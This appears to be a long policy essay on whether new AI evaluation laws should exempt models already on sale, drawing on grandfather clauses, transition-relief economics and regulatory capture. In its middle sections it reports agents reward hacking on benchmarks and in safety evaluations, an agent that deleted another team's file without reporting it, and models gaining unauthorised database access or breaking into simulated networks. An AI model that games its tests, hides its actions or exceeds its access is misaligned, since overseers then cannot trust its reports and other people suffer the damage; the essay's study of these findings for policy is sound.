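A model's share can also fall sharply while its use hardly changes, and the harm an untested model can do depends on its use, not its share. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so revenue from the median model still on sale at the end of the year was only 8 per cent lower than at the start. Developers rarely changed a model's price, so revenue is a fair guide to use.

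But OpenRouter grew faster than the industry's largest companies. Measured against the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the same model's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent, which implies a half-life of roughly five to eight months, close to the illustrative value of six.

### Models that nobody can retire

Meta no longer updates or supports its open-weight Llama models, but *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, reports that they are still by far the most downloaded Western models. Downloads measure use imperfectly, since one user may download a model many times and another may use a single copy for years.

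Researchers keep using models for longer than OpenRouter's customers do. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) counted how many scientific papers used each of 62 language models as part of their method. Use of the 2022 models peaked about two years after release, and use of the 2023 models after a year and a half. The time a model's use stayed above half its peak shrank by 23 per cent with each later release year.

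Trišović found that a model's release year predicted its lifespan better than whether its weights were open. This is some evidence against treating open-weight models as permanent, since researchers abandon them for better ones too. But the study included only models with at least three years of recorded use, which leaves out any that researchers dropped sooner. It also covered only scientific use, and a criminal with a model that still works has less reason than a researcher to upgrade.

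The number of papers citing models that developers have withdrawn or plan to withdraw nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, according to *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026). Some of the researchers probably ran their experiments while the models were current and published later.

Businesses also keep old open-weight versions running beside newer ones. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found this among open-weight models that companies host for others. It plausibly suggests that customers who have already tested a version and tuned a product around it have a stable baseline, and may not find a better model worth repeating that work.

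There is no good measurement of h for open-weight models across all uses. Even if most users leave quickly, the exemption never ends by itself, because these models have no shutdown date that would force the last few per cent to stop using them.

### What developers tested, and what came out later

Many exempt models would already have had some testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day the company released the model, covers tests of biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, the model's ability to improve AI systems, and the strength of its safeguards. A legal duty to run similar tests would add less for a model like this than for one whose developer published nothing. But OpenAI chose the tests and reported the results itself.

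The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an outside check on models already in use, on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by finding shortcuts that satisfy the scoring without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

The benchmark puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

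| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

An exemption for models in use would treat all six the same way. The range also shows that being on the market is a poor guide to how a model behaves, even among models from the same company. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

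The scores show how often a model cheated in 25 scenarios, not how often it cheats for real customers or how much damage the cheating does. They do not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, which requires other tests. They also do not show whether the developers knew about the cheating before release. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are realistic.

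Some people see cheating on small tasks as a warning about bigger ones, as in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The benchmark doesn't test this, but InternetUA cites an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

Cheating also makes other safety tests less reliable, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer can appear to have an ability it lacks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

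Other problems come to light only when people use a model. The public database *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, had collected 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI model classed 121 of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't turn the count into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed successfully.

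In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented. Their examples include models that exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A rule that required tests only before release would miss risks that testers had not yet thought to look for, in both new and old models.

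### Would developers rush, or hold on to old models?

A cut-off date gives a developer a reason to release a model early, perhaps before finishing its own safety tests. The developer would gain little by doing so if the rule required only a report it would have published anyway, but much more if the rule required a licence that held up the release for months. Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that a developer whose model waited 12 weeks while its rivals carried on would launch with about half the share it could have had.

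Two releases in 2025 are evidence against a rush to beat the EU's cut-off of 2 August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If they had released these models in Europe a week earlier, both companies would have had two extra years to comply. But two releases can't settle the matter, since other developers may have behaved differently, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have expected the duties to be a small burden.

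The second incentive is to keep exempt models in service for longer, as the owners of old American power plants did. AI developers have less reason to do this, because models lose customers quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a company that stopped releasing new models would lose its share at a rate equivalent to about 87 per cent a year. Old models also occupy computers that a developer could use for new ones, which Anthropic gives as its reason for retiring them.

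A strict rule could still prolong the use of exempt models by slowing down their competitors. In Zhang and colleagues' model of the market, an old model loses market share in proportion to how fast its rivals improve. If a licensing rule halved that pace, the half-life of that share would double from 12 weeks to 24, and an exempt model would keep 22 per cent of its share after a year instead of 5 per cent. The halving is hypothetical, but in the same model of the market, developers release less often when each release has a higher fixed cost, including the cost of evaluation.

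### Are the newest models the dangerous ones?

An exemption would leave little risk untested if old models were much less dangerous than new ones. The best recent evidence on this is AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness and tested whether three OpenAI models could find a way in without human help. It turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results measure what the models are capable of, not what the public can get them to do.

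EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, succeeded in all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra, from September, succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time.

The effect of an exemption would therefore depend heavily on its date. A cut-off of 1 August 2026 would have exempted GPT-5.6 Sol but still required evaluations of both of the more dangerous models. A cut-off of 1 October would have exempted GPT-6 Astra as well. Any cut-off exempts the most capable models released by that date.

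A dangerous ability also remains dangerous after a better model is released. If GPT-6 Astra can break into a company's network today, it will still be able to break into a similar network in 2028, unless companies have improved their defences. Attackers may even prefer the older model if the newer one has stronger safeguards. With an open-weight model, they can remove the safeguards.

New models can also be safer in some respects. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best record at breaking into AISI's network but the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. Replacing an old model with it could reduce careless damage by agents but increase the danger from a skilled attacker who got past its safeguards.

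An exemption leaves the most untested at the start, when it covers models that have just come out. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 18 Claude models as still available, some only to approved customers. An exemption for models in use that took effect on 1 January 2027 would cover all 18. Sixteen came out in 2026, and Anthropic has said it will not retire the two newest before 9 November 2027.

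## Where does the comparison with voter registration fail, and what survives?

The comparison with voter registration fails because exempting existing AI models would not repeat the wrong done to Southern voters. Southern lawmakers designed the literacy tests to exclude people, and courts eventually responded by letting newcomers register on the old, easy terms. If an AI test reliably finds dangerous models, the fair remedy is instead to test the older models too. But some of the questions that judges and critics asked about the Southern clauses apply equally to an AI law, as does a warning about who gets to write the test.

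### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the argument from the Southern clauses to AI goes like this:

1. The grandfather clauses excused a favoured group from a new test.
2. Excusing that group defeated the purpose of the test.
3. An exemption for existing AI models is like the clauses in the way that matters.
4. So an exemption for existing models would defeat the purpose of evaluating them.

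The first step is historical fact. The next two are harder to establish, because the analogy holds only if the Southern exemption defeated the test and whatever made it do so is also present in AI law.

### Which purpose did the clause defeat?

The stated purpose of the literacy tests was to ensure that voters could read, and the exemption defeated that purpose by keeping illiterate white men on the rolls.

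The drafters' real purpose was white rule, and the exemption served it well. Louisiana's delegates estimated that the tests alone would exclude about 30,000 white voters, and they refused to accept that loss. Du Bois put the number of white Southern voters who could not read or write at 100,000. The exemption defeated the test's purpose only if we mean a purpose that the drafters did not hold.

An evaluation rule can also have several purposes. Suppose one takes effect on 1 January 2027 and exempts every model already on sale. If lawmakers want to know whether the AI agents that companies use today can break into computer networks, they will learn almost nothing from the rule in January, and a little more each month as customers move to newer models. If they mainly fear what the next models will be able to do, the exemption matters much less, because every later model must still be tested.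 And if some supporters of the rule want to slow down new competitors, the exemption serves that purpose.

So the conclusion holds for a rule meant to find dangers in models already in use, but it weakens as those models go out of use. The Southern record is a reason not to take a legislature's stated purpose on trust, though it can't show which purpose a legislature has in mind today.

### Voters and products

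Voting is a right, and the Southern laws took it from people who had it. A model has no comparable right to stay on the market. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing national security. The department lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Such a suspension can hurt a company and its customers, and they may have good reason to object to how the government acted, but it doesn't take a political right from anyone.

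Another difference is that a literacy test harmed the man who failed it without making his neighbours safer, whereas evaluating a model for dangerous abilities protects third parties, such as a hospital whose network an attacker might break into with the model's help.

The Southern clauses used ancestry as a stand-in for race, which the Fifteenth Amendment forbids states to use. No comparable rule stops lawmakers from sorting products by date, and courts routinely enforce date-based protections. In *Comstock v. Zoning Board of Appeals of Gloucester* (2020), the Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed a ruling that had blocked owners from replacing a dilapidated garage with a new one on the same footprint. The garage stood about five feet from the neighbour's land, where local rules require ten, but Massachusetts law gives some protection to buildings older than the zoning rules they break.

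A release date also differs from ancestry because a developer can choose it. Ancestry was the more unfair criterion because people couldn't change it, but for the same reason the Southern clauses gave no one a reason to change their behaviour in order to qualify. A cut-off date for AI models is easier to exploit because it gives developers a reason to rush to release models before the date.

The exemptions also differ in how long they last. A man who enrolled under Louisiana's clause kept his vote for life, whereas developers shut down most hosted models within a couple of years. Open-weight models are closer to the voter's case because nobody can recall them.

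Most of these differences weaken the comparison with the clauses of 1898, which also looked back 31 years and took no account of who was registered at the time. An exemption for existing models would protect whatever is in place on the day the rule begins. The closest Southern parallel is permanent registration. In Madison Parish, Louisiana, 1,760 white voters had registered without any test when the registrar introduced new tests in 1962, and they never had to take them. A law that tests only new models works the same way.

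### Why the remedy reverses

In Madison Parish, the Fifth Circuit let newcomers register on nearly the same easy terms as existing voters, an approach called the freezing principle. If lawmakers copied it for AI, they would let companies release new models untested because nobody had tested the old ones, which would make little sense for a safety rule.

The court's reasons don't apply to AI models. The Fifth Circuit described its order as a way to remove the consequences of past discrimination, and said those consequences remained even if the registrar now treated every applicant alike. No evaluation rule existed when developers released the older AI models, so there is no past wrong for a court to undo. Dropping the voting test also meant losing almost nothing, because the Louisiana judges thought it measured so little.

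| Remedy | For voters in Louisiana | For AI models, if the test is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Test only newcomers | Keeps white voters in control | Leaves older models unexamined |
| Test nobody | Gives up a test that measured very little | Gives up whatever dangers the test would have found |
| Test everybody | Takes the vote from some people who have it | Restricts or withdraws older models that fail |

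The harm also differs in kind. Political power is relative, so the 1,760 white voters controlled the parish because more than 5,000 Black residents were unregistered, and each Black resident who joined the roll weakened that control. Releasing a second untested model doesn't reduce the danger from the first, and probably increases it.

Market share is relative, much as the weight of a vote is. A company that has to test its new model while its rivals' older ones are exempt can fairly complain that it bears a cost they escape. Testing every model or testing none would resolve that complaint, but only testing every model would also deal with the danger.

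Testing everybody was hard in Louisiana. Judges hesitated to cancel a whole state's voter rolls, and the Fifth Circuit thought it "unrealistic" to expect that purging white voters would undo decades of discrimination. There are far fewer models than voters, and a company can test any model it still runs. Open-weight models are harder to deal with, because a government can test them but can't withdraw the copies if a model fails.

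All this depends on the test being sound. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies use evaluations and benchmarks to draw regulators' attention away from legal duties and towards voluntary standards. A test can also be unsound because it measures how well a company fills in forms rather than how safe its model is. If the test is unsound, the reasoning of the Louisiana judges applies again, and the best remedy for unequal treatment is to drop the test for everyone.

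Some existing tests seem to measure something real. In simulated break-ins, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute found a sharp gap between OpenAI's newer models and an older one. A rule based on tests like these would be worth applying to old models. Each test needs its own justification, though, and a legislature that can't justify a test has a weak case for imposing it on anyone.

### What if the test was the weapon?

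The same history could instead suggest that people should worry more about the new test than about exempt models, particularly if the test is a licensing rule that established companies help to write. The literacy test kept people from voting, and the exemption only spared one group from it.

The history strongly supports this reading. The essay *A Mockery in the Name of a Barrier* describes voter registration in Issaquena County, Mississippi, where Black residents made up 68 per cent of the population. All 133 white applicants passed the literacy requirement. Of the 90 Black residents who tried to register between July 1964 and February 1965, nine succeeded. Mississippi had no grandfather clause and didn't need one, because the registrar decided who passed.

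The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI safety rules will favour established firms. It draws on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists want limits on alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers want the same limits because they profit when legal sellers close. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the big developers as the bootleggers. Even if the advocates are sincere, compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, which gives the large companies an advantage.

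R Street also suggests that competition may lead AI firms to seek protection from the state. The lead in AI has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and R Street says that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023.

This explains well why a company might want protective rules, but it isn't evidence that the current rules protect any company from competitors. The state laws put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, so start-ups avoid them. To raise its rivals' costs, an established company would need a different kind of law, such as one requiring approval before release.

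### Who is asking for rules

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. FINRA is American securities brokers' self-regulatory organisation. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea.

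A body that vets models before release would exempt models already on sale without anyone having to write an exemption, unless its founders also required it to test older models. The exempt models would include the current ones of every company whose chief executive has praised the body.

Several writers distrust the AI companies' motives. When Axios reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI were begging for limits, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) added that perhaps they just wanted to lock in their position and keep out competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs' warnings come as lower-priced open-weight rivals from China are reducing their market lead. Masnick (2026) of the technology blog Techdirt accuses Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model,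 of opposing a ban on such models while asking for limits that would remove everything good about them.

These are reasons to read the companies' proposals closely, but they aren't evidence that the warnings are false, since a company can be right about a danger and also stand to gain from a rule against it.

Another worry doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Caputo warns that if regulators try to create choke points in AI development to have something to control, they could artificially concentrate the industry and invite capture, in which an industry steers its regulation towards its own interests at the public's expense.

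The main reply is that regulatory capture usually weakens rules instead of turning them against competitors. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* None of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three mentioned the use of rules to affect competition. One of the three said AI companies were not yet seeking barriers to entry because they had not managed to commercialise their products. Another said such barriers meant little in a business with billion-dollar training runs.

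The point about commercialisation is much weaker now that the leading companies have large revenues to protect. The point about training costs still has some force, since a developer that can pay for a training run of that size can pay for the tests. But a long wait for a licence could hurt a developer more than the cost of testing, because customers move to newer models so quickly.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also found that the industry mostly resisted rules. The researchers marked 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles. The most common justifications included the claims that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, both of which are arguments for less regulation. The count depends on what journalists chose to cover and which articles were sampled, and the researchers say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs.

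Events in Washington since the summer fit the same pattern. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, reports that industry would run both regulators then under consideration. Even so, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. On 29 September, AI executives signed a commitment at the White House that they called "morally binding". Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, notes that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

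*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of capture under a single government regulator, but concedes that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage rather than trying to build new barriers. Critics of the state bills object, among other things, that compliance might burden small open-source developers more than big labs. The Institute for Law & AI grants that such criticisms aren't exactly wrong, but says they easily become objections that would rule out any law.

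I would guess from this evidence that weak rules are the more common danger, but the two fears are compatible, and an exemption raises both. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about exemptions for particular companies. The same person described a less visible method, in which a large company asks lawmakers to write its existing practices into law, so that it changes nothing while its competitors have to catch up. This works much like a grandfather clause without a cutoff date, because the company already complies when the law takes effect.

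Louisiana's constitution of 1898 combined a hard test with a way for the drafters' own voters to avoid it. An AI law would come close to that if established companies helped write a demanding test for new models and got their existing ones exempted. The Issaquena figures suggest looking at who administers the test as well as at the written rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart stress that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a federal agency, and they want Congress to create a public agency for AI. An industry body that did neither would put the companies closer to the registrar's position.

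### Questions that carry over

Four questions from the Southern record still work on an AI law, because none of them requires voters and models to be alike.

To challenge the date in Oklahoma's clause, the government's lawyer asked whose treatment would change if the date moved. Suppose lawmakers announce an evaluation rule on 1 October that takes effect on 1 January. Company A released a model on 19 September, Company B will release one in November, and Company C will release one in February. If the rule exempts models on sale by 1 January, A's and B's models are both exempt. If it exempts only those on sale by 1 October, B's model has to be evaluated.

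The October date does single out B in effect, but it has an ordinary justification, because with that date nobody gains by rushing out a model after the announcement. A cut-off of 20 September would have no such justification if it were chosen only because A had released its model the day before. The U.S. Supreme Court objected to Oklahoma's clause as "resting upon no discernible reason" other than a wish to disregard the Fifteenth Amendment.

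The test is harder to apply to AI than to Oklahoma's grandfather clause. The 1866 date divided almost an entire population by race, which could hardly happen by accident. There are so few frontier developers that nearly any date will help one of them and hurt another, so an unequal effect proves very little, and the test depends almost entirely on finding a reason for the date. The EU's date of 2 August 2025 passes easily because its rules for general-purpose models began to apply that day.

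A cutoff date can be justified and still apply to the wrong thing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the model a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. A model released in 2025 gains new abilities when it runs inside an agent built in 2027, but its release date stays the same.

*Does the exemption pass down?* Du Bois called the Southern clause a "hereditary privilege", but an inherited exemption can have limits, as it does in Massachusetts zoning law. A protected building there generally loses its protection if the owner makes structural changes. The rules are looser for houses. An owner can even replace a house with one that breaks the same rules slightly more, if the local board finds that the new house won't be substantially worse for the neighbourhood. But if the new house would break a rule that the old one obeyed, the owner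 needs a variance, which is much harder to get.

An AI law could borrow the idea by letting an updated model keep its exemption for what the old one could already do and requiring the developer to test any new ability. But while anyone can measure a garage, finding out what a model can do takes an evaluation, so the developer would have to do much of the work that the exemption was meant to spare it.

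Some grandfather clauses never close. North Carolina stopped enrolling men under its clause in 1908, but Oklahoma set no closing date. Modern regulators also create open-ended categories. FDA's *Pre-Existing Tobacco Products* defines its category as products that companies were selling in the United States on 15 February 2007, and the category still exists nearly twenty years later. An exemption for a hosted AI model will usually end when the developer shuts the model down, but one for an open-weight model will continue unless the law ends it.

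Would the rule pass without the exemption? In the South it would not have, and according to NCpedia, North Carolina's drafters knew this. The people who wanted the literacy test would not accept it for themselves, which is strong evidence that it was meant to exclude others.

Asking those exempt from a test whether they would accept it reveals less for AI than for voter registration. A developer might oppose testing its older models because the test is useless, because it fears the results, or because it would rather spend the money on new ones. Lawmakers could still easily ask each company that supports pre-release testing whether it would accept the same test for every model it now sells. If a company says no, lawmakers should find out why before they write the exemption.

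### The objection to comparing them at all

Some readers will find the comparison offensive whatever its logic. The literacy tests shut out citizens, many of them former slaves or the children of slaves, and some risked their lives to register, whereas nothing comparable has happened to a software product. The details make the comparison more offensive, because new applicants in Louisiana correspond to new AI models, which puts Black citizens in the place of products that the state has good reason to suspect.

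That seems to me a sound objection to comparing the models with the people, but not to comparing how the two rules work. One can ask whether there is a reason for a cutoff date without suggesting that anyone affected by it resembles a Black voter in 1910. But it is easy to slip from one comparison into the other, because the history provokes disgust, and disgust can persuade people without an argument. An opponent of exemptions could use it by calling them grandfather clauses, and an opponent of licensing could use it by calling licensing a literacy test.

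If the objection to exempting old AI models is that exempt products can last for decades and do most of the damage, the Clean Air Act's exemption for old coal boilers already illustrates it, with better numbers. The history of Southern voter registration is useful only for what the boilers don't illustrate, mainly how a neutral-looking date can hide a purpose and how an exemption can win votes for a test.

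### Dropping the word

Some institutions have stopped using the term "grandfathering" because of its origins. In a footnote to the Gloucester garage case, the Massachusetts Appeals Court declined to use the term "because we acknowledge that it has racist origins". The court still applied the protection that the term describes.

The FDA changed "grandfathered tobacco product" to "pre-existing tobacco product" on 19 August 2022. Its slides on the change cite the racist voting laws, the tobacco centre's commitment to diversity and inclusion, and the new term's greater precision. The FDA's public database, *Standalone Pre-Existing Tobacco Product Determinations*, mentions only precision. The definition did not change, and companies did not have to resubmit anything.

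The Reform Club blog post *The Origins of the "Grandfather Clause" Are Actually in Northern Anti-Immigrant Bias* (2020) argues that the Massachusetts court got its history wrong and that the term was used earlier in the North, against Irish, German and British immigrants. It cites a Google chart showing the phrase in books from before the Civil War.

The post's claim about the practice is better supported than its claim about the phrase. Massachusetts and Connecticut had literacy tests for voters from the mid-1850s, decades before any Southern state adopted a grandfather clause, and Maine's test of 1892 exempted people who could already vote. But a chart of word counts doesn't show what a phrase meant, and scanned books often carry the wrong date. Newspapers were using "grandfather clause" for North Carolina's proposed amendment by February 1899. The modern legal phrase seems to come from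 the Southern voting laws, though the idea of exempting existing voters is older.

The post also objects that the court condemned a word and left the practice alone. That is accurate, but it is a fault only if the practice is wrong, and letting a family rebuild its garage is not racist. The post quotes a linguist, Nicole Holliday, who said she would not correct her own mother for saying "grandfathered" in conversation but that replacing the word was "not too much to ask".

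In an AI law, a neutral term such as "existing model" is useful because it describes what the law covers, but it can also make an exemption sound like a technicality. Tobacco companies kept the same status under the new name, with the same cutoff date of 15 February 2007, and anyone judging whether that status is justified still has to ask why that date was chosen.

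## What are the reasons for an exemption, and which terms would meet them?

Most reasons for exempting existing AI models from a new evaluation rule support narrower relief than a lasting exemption, usually extra time. A law can give customers time to adjust, or excuse a developer from producing records it never kept, and still require a test of every model in use. Open-weight models need separate treatment because nobody can withdraw them if they fail the test.

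### Should a new law spare people who acted under the old one?

Economists and lawyers use the term transition relief for anything that softens a change in the law for people who acted under the old one, including exemptions, extra time and cash payments. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow argued against most transition relief. He treated a change in the law as one more business risk, which markets usually handle better than governments. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, credits the article with overturning the conventional view.

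Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares legal change to a flood. People build less on a flood plain if they expect to pay for flood damage themselves, and too much if the government always pays. Similarly, a company that expects to lose money when the government bans a harmful product has a reason to make less of it beforehand, unless it expects an exemption.

Suppose an AI developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a government will soon require safety tests. Preparing for the tests while building a model would cost 10 million dollars, and doing so after release would cost 30 million. If the law will cover existing models, waiting has an expected cost of 18 million, so the developer prepares now. An exemption for existing models would remove this incentive, because waiting would cost nothing.

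Shareholders may still lose money when the law changes, but Kaplow points out that they can protect themselves by owning shares in many companies. His argument assumes the new law is good. If a law bans something harmless, companies that prepare for it waste their money, and an exemption limits the damage.

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, gives a reason to exempt some old products even from a good law. Suppose a factory's smoke would do 40 million dollars of damage over the factory's remaining life. A scrubber the owner bought five years ago reduces the damage to 15 million, and a better one costing 10 million would reduce it to 10 million. Replacing the old scrubber would cost 10 million and prevent 5 million of damage. At a new factory with no scrubber, the same 10 million would prevent 30 million of damage, so the law should require the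 better scrubber only at the new factory.

Shavell limits this argument to lasting precautions, such as equipment. It does not cover repeated effort, such as inspecting a tank for leaks, because this year's inspections cost the same whatever the owner did last year. Evaluating an AI model is much closer to inspecting a tank than to buying a scrubber, since the test doesn't make earlier investments worthless. The argument better supports excusing an old model from a rule about how developers must train models, because complying would mean paying for the training again.

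Kaplow's and Shavell's arguments can both apply to the same product. Relief makes most sense when complying late costs far more than complying from the start and the company could not have seen the rule coming. Neither condition justifies permanent relief. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them. They were writing about old American power plants, whose exemption Shavell also criticises for lasting too long and continuing after major changes to the plants.

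Lawmakers also need to choose the rule for new products and the relief for old ones together. If the rule is very strict and the exemption is generous, few new products may appear, and the strict rule would then cover very little. For AI, a few weeks of tests on every model in use could find more dangers than a year-long approval process for new models only.

### Customers who rely on a model

A hospital may have spent a year checking a model and building it into its records system. If a law made the developer switch the model off until it passed a test, the hospital would lose access to it through no fault of its own.

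Kaplow considers reliance arguments circular, because people can reasonably expect the law to spare them only if it usually does. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, adds that nobody can say where reliance begins, since a firm that was only planning a factory relied on the old law too. These points answer the claim that the hospital has a right to relief, but a sudden switch-off would still be disruptive, and Huber accepts that nobody can comply with a new rule immediately.

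Customers cannot rely on hosted models for long anyway. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they change or retire a model. A year after Facchini audited four models in September 2025, their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit.

A dated grace period meets this reason if the model stays in service while testers examine it. The period has to be short compared with the 16 months that developers typically keep a model running. A model halfway through that life when the rule starts has eight months left, so it would still be in service at a six-month deadline but would be retired before a one-year deadline. Six months is also the longest notice that any of these providers promises.

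Companies can avoid a deadline by getting lawmakers to extend it, and regulators may fail to enforce it. American law gave the owners of existing underground storage tanks until December 1998 to upgrade or close them, although tanks installed after May 1986 already had to meet the newer standard. Owners who missed the deadline faced fines of up to 11,000 dollars a day, but Huber cites a 2001 government estimate that more than a quarter of the country's tanks still did not comply with the regulations. Missed deadlines can also make later ones less credible.

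An AI law could require each developer to either book a test or publish a final shutdown date early in the grace period. Some developers would try to postpone the shutdown, so the date would have to be binding.

The hospital relies on the version it checked, which is no reason to exempt later versions or models that other companies derive from it. An exemption based on that reliance would therefore not extend to them. A developer could get around this limit by updating the model without changing its name. Facchini proposes that providers label every response with the version that produced it, which would make such updates easier to detect.

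A strict rule that updated models cannot inherit an exemption could also discourage developers from fixing security flaws, much as owners of exempt power plants avoided upgrades that would have ended their exemption. Lawmakers could let repaired models stay exempt, but developers would then have a reason to describe every update as a repair.

### Rules that nobody could have known about

People often say that it is unfair to change the rules after a company has acted. It would be unfair to fine a company for not testing a model it released in early 2023, before the evaluation rule existed. But asking the company to test a model that it still sells in 2027 does not punish it for anything it did in the past.

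Kaplow would sometimes go further and make companies pay for harm from before the law changed. He thinks this can be efficient if a product was dangerous all along, because companies that expect it will look for dangers themselves. The American Superfund law of 1980 did something similar by making companies pay to clean up waste, including waste they had dumped legally. Huber reports that it caused a great deal of litigation, which is a reason for caution about copying it.

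This reason is also weaker for newer models. A company that releases a frontier model in late 2026 can hardly be surprised by an evaluation rule, since the EU already has one.

The narrowest term is a grace period only for models that were on the market when lawmakers announced the bill. A later cut-off gives companies a reason to rush out models before it. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) models firms that expect the government to hand out free rights based on past use, such as fishing quotas. In the model, firms race to build up a record of use before the system starts, and catch more fish than they would with no regulation. Nash, in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, recommends basing such rights on a period before the announcement, when firms had no reason to act strategically.

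An early cutoff date can fail too. Large companies often hear about a bill before the public does, and if lawmakers regularly use announcement dates as the cutoff, companies will learn to act before the announcement. If a bill failed and returned a year later, developers would argue that only the second announcement counts. If derived models inherited the exemption, a developer could release a weak model before the cutoff and upgrade it afterwards.

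### Missing records

The EU lets developers of older models explain why training records are missing. Testers can still examine the finished model without those records. The results would be harder to interpret because the model may have seen the test questions during training, but testers can write new ones. A waiver therefore needs to cover only the missing records.

A register of existing models would show which records are missing. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registers of frontier models with no licensing requirement. Developers would report each model's size, training data, training computation and test results before release, and would check the entry twice a year. The proposal set its threshold for inclusion above the models already in use in September 2024, so the register would have excluded them.

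There is little reason to leave existing models off a register. Huber finds that American environmental laws usually require the same disclosures from every company in an industry, new or existing. Writing a short entry with a model's name, version, release date, past tests and missing records would take a developer little effort. The regulator could also use the register to count the models that need testing.

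McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and keep information only on the most capable models. That saves paperwork, but a less capable model with weaker safeguards could go unlisted. Some companies might not register at all, so the proposal would require businesses to check that a model is on the register before using it.

A waiver for missing records also rewards companies that keep poor records or lose them. Lawmakers could limit it to records that were already gone when they announced the bill, and require companies to preserve the rest.

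### Too few evaluators

Only a few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and urge governments to build their capacity quickly. Testing old models may leave evaluators less time for new ones, which may be more capable.

Evaluators' limited capacity is a reason to test the riskiest models first. Suppose 75 older models are in use and evaluators can test five a month on top of their work on new releases. Testing all of them would take 15 months, but evaluators would finish the 15 riskiest in the first three, and developers will have retired some of the others before their turn comes. The risk ranking could depend on a model's abilities, how many people use it, how strong its safeguards are and whether its weights are public.

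Developers would supply much of the information for the ranking, so they could make a model look less risky than it is. A long queue can also turn into an exemption. American hazardous-waste law let existing sites operate under looser standards until the EPA decided on their permits. Thousands of applications piled up, and sites operated this way for years.

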